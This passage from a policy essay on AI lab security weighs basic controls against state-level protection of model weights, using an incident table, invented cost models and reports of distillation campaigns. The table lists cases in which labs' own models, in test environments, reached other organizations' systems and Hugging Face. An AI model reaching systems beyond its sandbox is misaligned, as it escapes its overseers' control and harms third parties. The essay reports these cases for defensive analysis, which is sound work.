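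Most of this fits the view that basic security should come first. The labs have moved engineers to repairs and monitoring, restricted physical access, and extended controls they already had. The intelligence recruits are the main exception, since a company worried only about criminals would have less use for them. Anthropic's prototype is a modest start on the slower work of defending against states. None of these accounts describes a large purchase that state-level defense would require, such as a shielded data center or a custom chip.

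However, labs have good reasons to keep such purchases quiet. Anthropic removes details from its public roadmap partly so that attackers can't learn about its defenses. A single unannounced building contract could also exceed all the visible spending on basic security. Even at $1 million each, 150 engineers would cost $150 million a year, while Nevo estimates that full-scale secure facilities would cost tens of billions.

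### Stronger protection for the riskiest models

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes "differential security", a compromise between the two views in which a lab starts with its most dangerous internal models. The lab would apply a stricter standard, roughly SL4, to any internal model that poses more risk than its best public one.

The lab would begin with a complete inventory of its models, because it may have many versions that the public never sees. Some do internal work such as AI research. Some lack safeguards so that staff can test their full abilities, and some are made to misbehave so that researchers can study the problem. Others have fewer restrictions for trusted security specialists. An automated process would pick out the models that need a full assessment of their abilities, their access to internal systems, and the harm that could follow if someone stole or altered them. OpenAI's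 rule could miss some of these models, because a lab may never test a minor internal version to see whether it is Critical.

The case for state-level defenses is strongest for a model that is more capable than any on sale. Anthropic's August report covers an unreleased "Model 2", which scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for the company's researchers, according to thezvi. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A thief who took Model 2 might get a research tool that no customer can buy. An unreleased model is also easier to isolate than a commercial one, because it doesn't have to answer millions of people over the internet.

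The case for stricter protection is weaker for a version without safeguards. Labs often make such versions from the same weights as a public model, and in 2025 Anthropic noted "the likely ease of bypassing or removing safeguards via fine-tuning". A thief who could not reach the unguarded version could steal the public one from a less secure server and strip its safeguards. Stricter protection for the unguarded version would still stop an intruder or employee from using it inside the lab, but it would do little against theft unless the public model were equally hard to steal.

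The restrictions would also disrupt researchers most when applied to the models they use every day. If a lab's best internal model writes much of its code, putting that model on an isolated network means moving the code, the test systems and many of the staff there too. Anthropic built its prototype to measure that disruption. The results could show whether a lab can protect one such model at SL4 without slowing the rest of its research, but the company has not published them.

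## Does a plan against states cover the basics?

In May 2026 Anthropic moved people from its study of isolated networks to a long list of smaller repairs. If a plan against states already included the basics, the company shouldn't have had to choose so sharply between the two. The incidents since 2022 test more directly whether such a plan includes the basics, because each involved a particular system that the SL5 standard either covers or leaves out. In the table's last column, "inside" means on the SL5 Network or in the protected rooms that house it.

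| Incident | Attacker | Route | What the attacker reached | Basic control that would probably have stopped or limited it | Does an SL5 plan cover that system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google designs, 2022–23 | Employee | Text copied into Notes and uploaded as PDFs | Chip and data center designs | Prompt review of upload logs | Only if the lab keeps such designs inside |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Outsider, whom OpenAI believed to be a private individual | Staff messaging system, through an undisclosed flaw | Research discussions | Patching or access limits, depending on the flaw | Only if the discussions move inside |
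| Anthropic website, March 2026 | None (outsiders found the files) | Uploads public by default | Nearly 3,000 unpublished files | Uploads private by default | No |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | None (anyone could download it) | Debugging file in a public release | 512,000 lines of source code | Automatic check of each release | No |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Small online group | Contractor's login and a guessed address | Use of a restricted model | Server check on which models each contractor may use | No, since covered models have no online customers |
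| Irregular's test environments, January–July 2026 | The labs' own models | Open internet connection | Other organizations' systems | Regular test for outside access | Only if the tests run inside |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's own models | Unknown flaw in a package service | Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's research systems | Limits on the service's traffic, and someone watching it | Only if the tests run inside |
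| OpenAI staff accounts, July 2026 | Three security researchers | Flaw in forum software, then sign-in tokens | ChatGPT accounts and a path to private code | Patching, and tokens that work only on the forum | Forum no; code only if it moves inside |
| OpenAI conference room, September 2026 | Employee (he has pleaded not guilty) | Hidden recorder | Dozens of meetings | Controlled entry and regular searches | Only if the meetings move inside |
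| Anthropic business software, October 2026 | Security startup | Flaws in sales and office programs | Staff messages, salaries, job offers | Fewer connected programs, each with less access | Programs no; messages only if they move inside |

The plan doesn't cover three of the ten systems. Its coverage of the other seven depends at least partly on what the lab decides to move inside. No lab has reported a theft of weights in any of these cases. The table also can't show that the basic controls would have stopped a more patient attacker, who might have found another way in.

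### Weights, messages and vendor software

The subsumption claim is nearly right about the storage of weights, partly right about staff messages, and mostly wrong about vendor software.

A lab that completed the SL5 plan, including the government baselines behind it, would have strong basic security around its weights. Even the March draft includes some ordinary controls that were missing in the incidents in the table. For example, a NIST control in the draft requires the lab to test regularly whether data can leave its network. Such a test would probably have exposed the open connection in Irregular's environments. Thiergart and colleagues also require that one of the two people who authorize any operation on the weights be a weight custodian vetted at the highest level.

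The claim that a plan against states covers the basics applies only to a finished plan. If the protected network opens in 2029, the weights of the lab's 2027 and 2028 models will sit on its existing machines, protected only by existing controls, and a thief could steal them before the network opens.

The plan protects only the staff messages that the lab keeps on the isolated network. Researchers would probably end up with one messaging system on that network and another on their ordinary laptops. A researcher who describes a failed experiment on the laptop has put that knowledge outside the protected network. The lab therefore needs rules about which topics belong on which system, how long it keeps old messages, and which programs can read them. These are basic controls, and a lab could build an isolated network without adopting any of them.

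Meetings raise the same difficulty. The standard bans microphones and cameras only in Red Zones, where visitors need a constant escort. An executive is unlikely to brief a foreign delegation there, so ordinary conference rooms will still need controlled entry and occasional searches.

The standard's rules on suppliers are thorough. A lab must list its suppliers, rank them by importance, assess them continuously and pass its security requirements down to their subcontractors. It must also examine "fourth- and fifth-party suppliers". Rules like these might have led Anthropic to ask what software Mercor depended on before hackers got into Mercor through LiteLLM.

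However, Thiergart and colleagues present these rules as protection against compromised hardware. Some of the guidance refers to "all suppliers", so a lab could apply it to payroll and sales software too. But the lab could also spend years examining its chipmakers and never check the programs through which Cathedral reached Anthropic's messages. A lab that likes these rules can apply them to its office software now, without waiting for a protected network.

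### The cheapest way in

All figures in this example are invented. An attacker can steal a lab's weights by exploiting a vendor's access for $0.1 million, by bribing an engineer for $2 million, or by tampering with chips before delivery for $200 million. Two attackers, one with $1 million to spend and the other with $100 million, both know these prices and choose the cheapest route.

| What the lab changes (invented figures) | Cheapest route | Attacker with $1 million | Attacker with $100 million |
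|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Vendor, $0.1 million | Can afford it | Can afford it |
| Raises the chip route to $1 billion | Vendor, $0.1 million | Can afford it | Can afford it |
| Raises bribery to $150 million | Vendor, $0.1 million | Can afford it | Can afford it |
| Raises the vendor route to $5 million | Bribery, $2 million | Can't afford it | Can afford it |
| Raises the vendor route and bribery to $150 million each | Either, $150 million | Can't afford it | Can't afford it |

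Securing the chips achieves nothing here while the other two routes stay cheap. Securing the vendor stops the poorer attacker and makes the richer one pay 20 times as much. Stopping the richer one requires securing both cheap routes. Even then, the chip route doesn't matter, because it already costs more than $100 million. Chip security becomes necessary only against an attacker who can spend more than $200 million, such as RAND's OC5 attacker, who has up to $1 billion.

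This supports doing the basics first, but the last row requires more than basic security. To raise the price of a bribe from $2 million to $150 million, the lab must limit what a corrupt engineer can accomplish, for example with two-person approval and a hardware cap on outgoing data. A better background check won't be enough. The cap is a state-level measure, but it also makes the vendor route harder, because both routes usually end with copying a huge file over the network. A control that many routes must pass through can be worth buying early, even if it is expensive.

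### What $50 million buys

A lab can also compare its options by expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by its cost. If, to use invented figures again, a lab faces a 50% chance each year of an ordinary breach costing $20 million and a 2% chance of a theft by a state costing $10 billion, its expected annual losses are $10 million from ordinary breaches and $200 million from state theft.

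If the lab spends $50 million a year on basic security, the chance of an ordinary breach falls to 20% and the chance of theft by a state falls to 1.5%. That saves $6 million on breaches and $50 million on state theft, or $56 million in total. If it spends the same sum on state-level measures alone, the chance of theft by a state falls to 1.9%, which saves $10 million.

Nearly all the estimated benefit of the basics depends on the assumption that they hinder states. This is plausible, since an intelligence service will use an unsecured vendor account, but nobody has measured the effect. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

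| Assumption (invented figures) | Basics save per year | State-level measures save per year |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $56 million | $10 million |
| A state theft costs $100 billion | $506 million | $100 million |
| Basics cut state theft only to 1.97% | $9 million | $10 million |
| State-level measures cut state theft to 1.4% | $56 million | $60 million |
| The lab already has the first round of basics, and a second round cuts breaches to 15% and state theft to 1.45% | $6 million | $10 million |

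If the theft did ten times as much damage, basics would still come first, and by a wider margin, because in this example they reduce the chance of theft by more. Advocates of state-level defenses, who often argue from the size of the loss, also need to show that their measures reduce the chance of theft more per dollar. State-level defenses would come first if basics barely hindered states, if state-level measures worked much better than assumed, or if the lab had already made the most useful basic repairs. The last condition is the most likely to hold at a well-run lab, where thieves can no longer use a weak vendor account to get around the expensive defenses.

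In the final row, neither option saves as much as the $50 million it costs. Much also depends on who bears the loss. If the lab would suffer only $1 billion of the $10 billion, the first round of basics would save it $11 million a year. The lab would then have no financial reason to spend the money, although society would gain. Nevo makes this kind of argument for government funding.

The example also treats the probabilities as fixed, whereas real attackers respond to what a lab does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models this response and compares the results with an older model by Gordon and Loeb, in which the attacker makes no strategic choices. It finds that a defender should generally spend substantially more than the older model recommends, and that the best plan can change abruptly with small differences in the system's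 initial vulnerability. The invented figures can therefore help compare two uses of the same money, but they are a poor guide to how much a lab should spend in total.

### Learning from attacks

A lab often doesn't know which route is cheapest for attackers, but it could wait for an attack to reveal that route and then close it. Böhme and Moore (2010) analyze this strategy in a model they call the "iterated weakest link". A defender faces 25 threats, each with its own defense, and can only estimate what each attack would cost. The attacker knows the true costs, picks the cheapest route still open, and attacks if it is profitable. The defender then learns which route was cheapest and can close it before the next round.

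In their numerical example, the asset is worth $1 million and each attack costs the defender $25,000. The defender expects the cheapest attack to cost the attacker about $15,000, and each further one $1,000 more. If the defender knows the costs exactly, it buys 11 defenses and suffers no attacks, because the twelfth-cheapest attack would cost the attacker $26,000. With moderate uncertainty, a defender that must buy everything at the start chooses 12 defenses and suffers attacks in 2.4% of rounds. A defender that can buy more later starts with nine and suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds, but it earns a higher return on its security spending (52.8% against 31.2%) because it wastes less on threats that never appear.

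Böhme and Moore find the same pattern in British card fraud. When banks began requiring PINs, fraud in shops fell, and criminals moved to foreign cash machines and purchases without the card present. Many banks then began checking PINs for online purchases too. On this view, a breach may result from a sensible strategy. The model includes only the defender's own costs, though, and Böhme and Moore accept that the public may need to intervene when a breach also harms others. They also find that large upfront costs make it worthwhile to buy more defenses in advance when uncertainty is moderate. This is relevant to shielded buildings and custom chips, which a lab can't buy a little at a time.

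Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, reach a similar conclusion under harsher assumptions. Their attacker knows how the defender has divided its budget, and the defender discovers each weakness only when the attacker uses it. After every attack, the defender shifts some of its budget toward the routes involved. Over many attacks, the attacker's average profit approaches what it would have been against the best fixed defense a fully informed planner could have chosen.

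The learning takes many attacks. Barth and colleagues prove a limit on the remaining gap, and its main term is *B*√(ln *n* / 2*T*), where *B* is the defense budget, *n* the number of routes and *T* the number of attacks. For a system with 100 routes, this term is 48% of the budget after ten attacks, 15% after 100 and 5% after 1,000. A lab's websites and office software may well face that many attempts. For these, Barth and colleagues recommend good monitoring and the ability to deploy fixes quickly. They also advise defenders to consider all past attacks, giving older ones less weight, and not to overreact to the latest.

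Their result holds only if no single attack is catastrophic, and the theft of a decisive model would be. The lab might learn how the thief got in, but it couldn't recover the copy. As Barth and colleagues put it, there is no "next round" in which to use the lesson. Böhme and Moore's defender can suffer 40 attacks before its losses equal the value of the asset, while a lab can lose most of a model's value in one. The lab therefore has to protect its weights against attacks it has never seen, and accept that it will spend some money on defenses no attacker ever tests.

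Labs can get some of the practice they lack without suffering a loss, by hiring people to attack their systems or by studying other companies' failures, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026. But a rival state needs to steal only one lab's best model, so the other labs might learn from the theft too late to prevent most of the damage.

Barth and colleagues also use their model to show that if only one target is worth attacking, a defender planning in advance should spend its whole budget on the narrowest set of routes that separates the attacker from that target. The SL5 enclaves follow the same logic. This allocation fails if attackers also value something else. In one example, a web server stands in front of a more valuable database, and the best defense spends half the budget on each. Protecting only the database leaves the server undefended, just as a lab that protects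 only its weights leaves its staff messages undefended.

Labs can learn only from attacks they know about, and the public record is a biased sample. It contains mistakes that anyone could find online, court cases against careless employees, and break-ins by security companies that wanted publicity. It also overrepresents labs that search their own logs and publish the results. It could easily miss thefts by states. Even if states had carried out ten successful thefts and each had a 2% chance of becoming public (both numbers are invented), there would be an 82% chance that none had become public. The incidents are therefore good evidence that particular controls failed, but a lab can't use them to estimate how often states succeed.

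### When each job has to start

Barth and colleagues also assume that the defender can move its budget freely. A lab can reassign a security engineer from firewalls to vendor accounts in a day, but it can't move money already spent on a half-built data center to a vendor review. The lab therefore has to decide on slow projects before the evidence arrives.

In a last example with invented figures, a lab needs a protected facility by the end of 2029. The facility takes 36 months to build, so work must start by the end of 2026. A vendor review takes three months, so the lab could start it as late as the end of September 2029 and meet the same deadline. If the review prevents $6 million of losses a year, though, the lab would do much better to start it at the end of 2026 as well. The review would then finish at the end of March 2027 and avoid about $16.5 million of losses before the facility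 opened.

The lab should start the vendor review and the facility at the same time if it has the people. If one team must do them in turn, it should start with the job that would cost more to delay. Suppose the facility would save $100 million a year once it opened. Doing the review first would delay the opening by three months and cost $25 million, while building the facility first would delay the review by 36 months and cost $18 million. The team should then start with the facility, even though the review is quicker and would bring benefits sooner. If the lab didn't need the facility until 2031, the team could do the review first without losing anything.

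The date is the hardest figure to know, but a lab can limit what it risks on a wrong guess by dividing the project into stages. If design, permits and negotiations take the first 12 of the 36 months, the lab can wait until the end of 2027 to decide whether to build, but only if it starts the design by the end of 2026. By the time it decides, it will have another year's evidence about how fast models are improving.

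### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also gain from a lab's model without breaking in or recruiting anyone, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and it is legitimate when a company does it with its own models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese firms of using distillation on an "industrial scale". OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier that year.

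In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI followed with a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and went through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide a customer's country. When a lab blocked one path, their software switched to another. They also checked whether a lab had deliberately made its answers worse.

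Some details of the agencies' account are uncertain. The agencies list GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although R1 had come out that January. They may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, which is hard to establish from access records because those don't show how much the answers improved the finished models. The Chinese embassy called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The practice is also not limited to Chinese companies. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train xAI's models.

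Basic security can make distillation slower and more expensive. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs from CISA's advisory, such as accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, and groups of accounts that act together. A lab can respond by shortening the model's visible reasoning, varying its answers, or quietly sending suspected accounts to a weaker model. But an honest business running an automated job overnight can look much the same, and would unknowingly pay for worse answers.

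After DeepSeek's early campaigns, American labs tightened their access controls, but a House committee found that Chinese users kept their access through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The agencies recommend that labs, cloud companies and resellers compare their observations, because the campaigns spread their requests so that no single company notices the whole pattern.

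A state-level plan doesn't close this route either, unless the lab stops selling the model. Thiergart and colleagues would keep covered models off the public internet, but the models a lab still sells would remain exposed. The cap on outgoing data wouldn't help much, because text is much smaller than weights. At 80 kilobytes per second, copying out a five-terabyte model would take about two years, but the same limit would let out about 1.7 billion tokens of text a day.

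Distillation is still worse for the copier than having the weights, because the copier needs its own model to train, chips and engineers, and gets only an imitation of the abilities it asked about. But it can be cheap. At an invented price of $20 per million tokens, five billion tokens would cost $100,000, the same as the cheapest route in the first example. A rival that can buy a useful imitation at that price gains less by stealing the weights of a model already on sale, so expensive protection for those weights prevents a smaller loss. Outsiders can't buy answers from an unreleased model, so a rival that wants its abilities would have to steal it or build its own.
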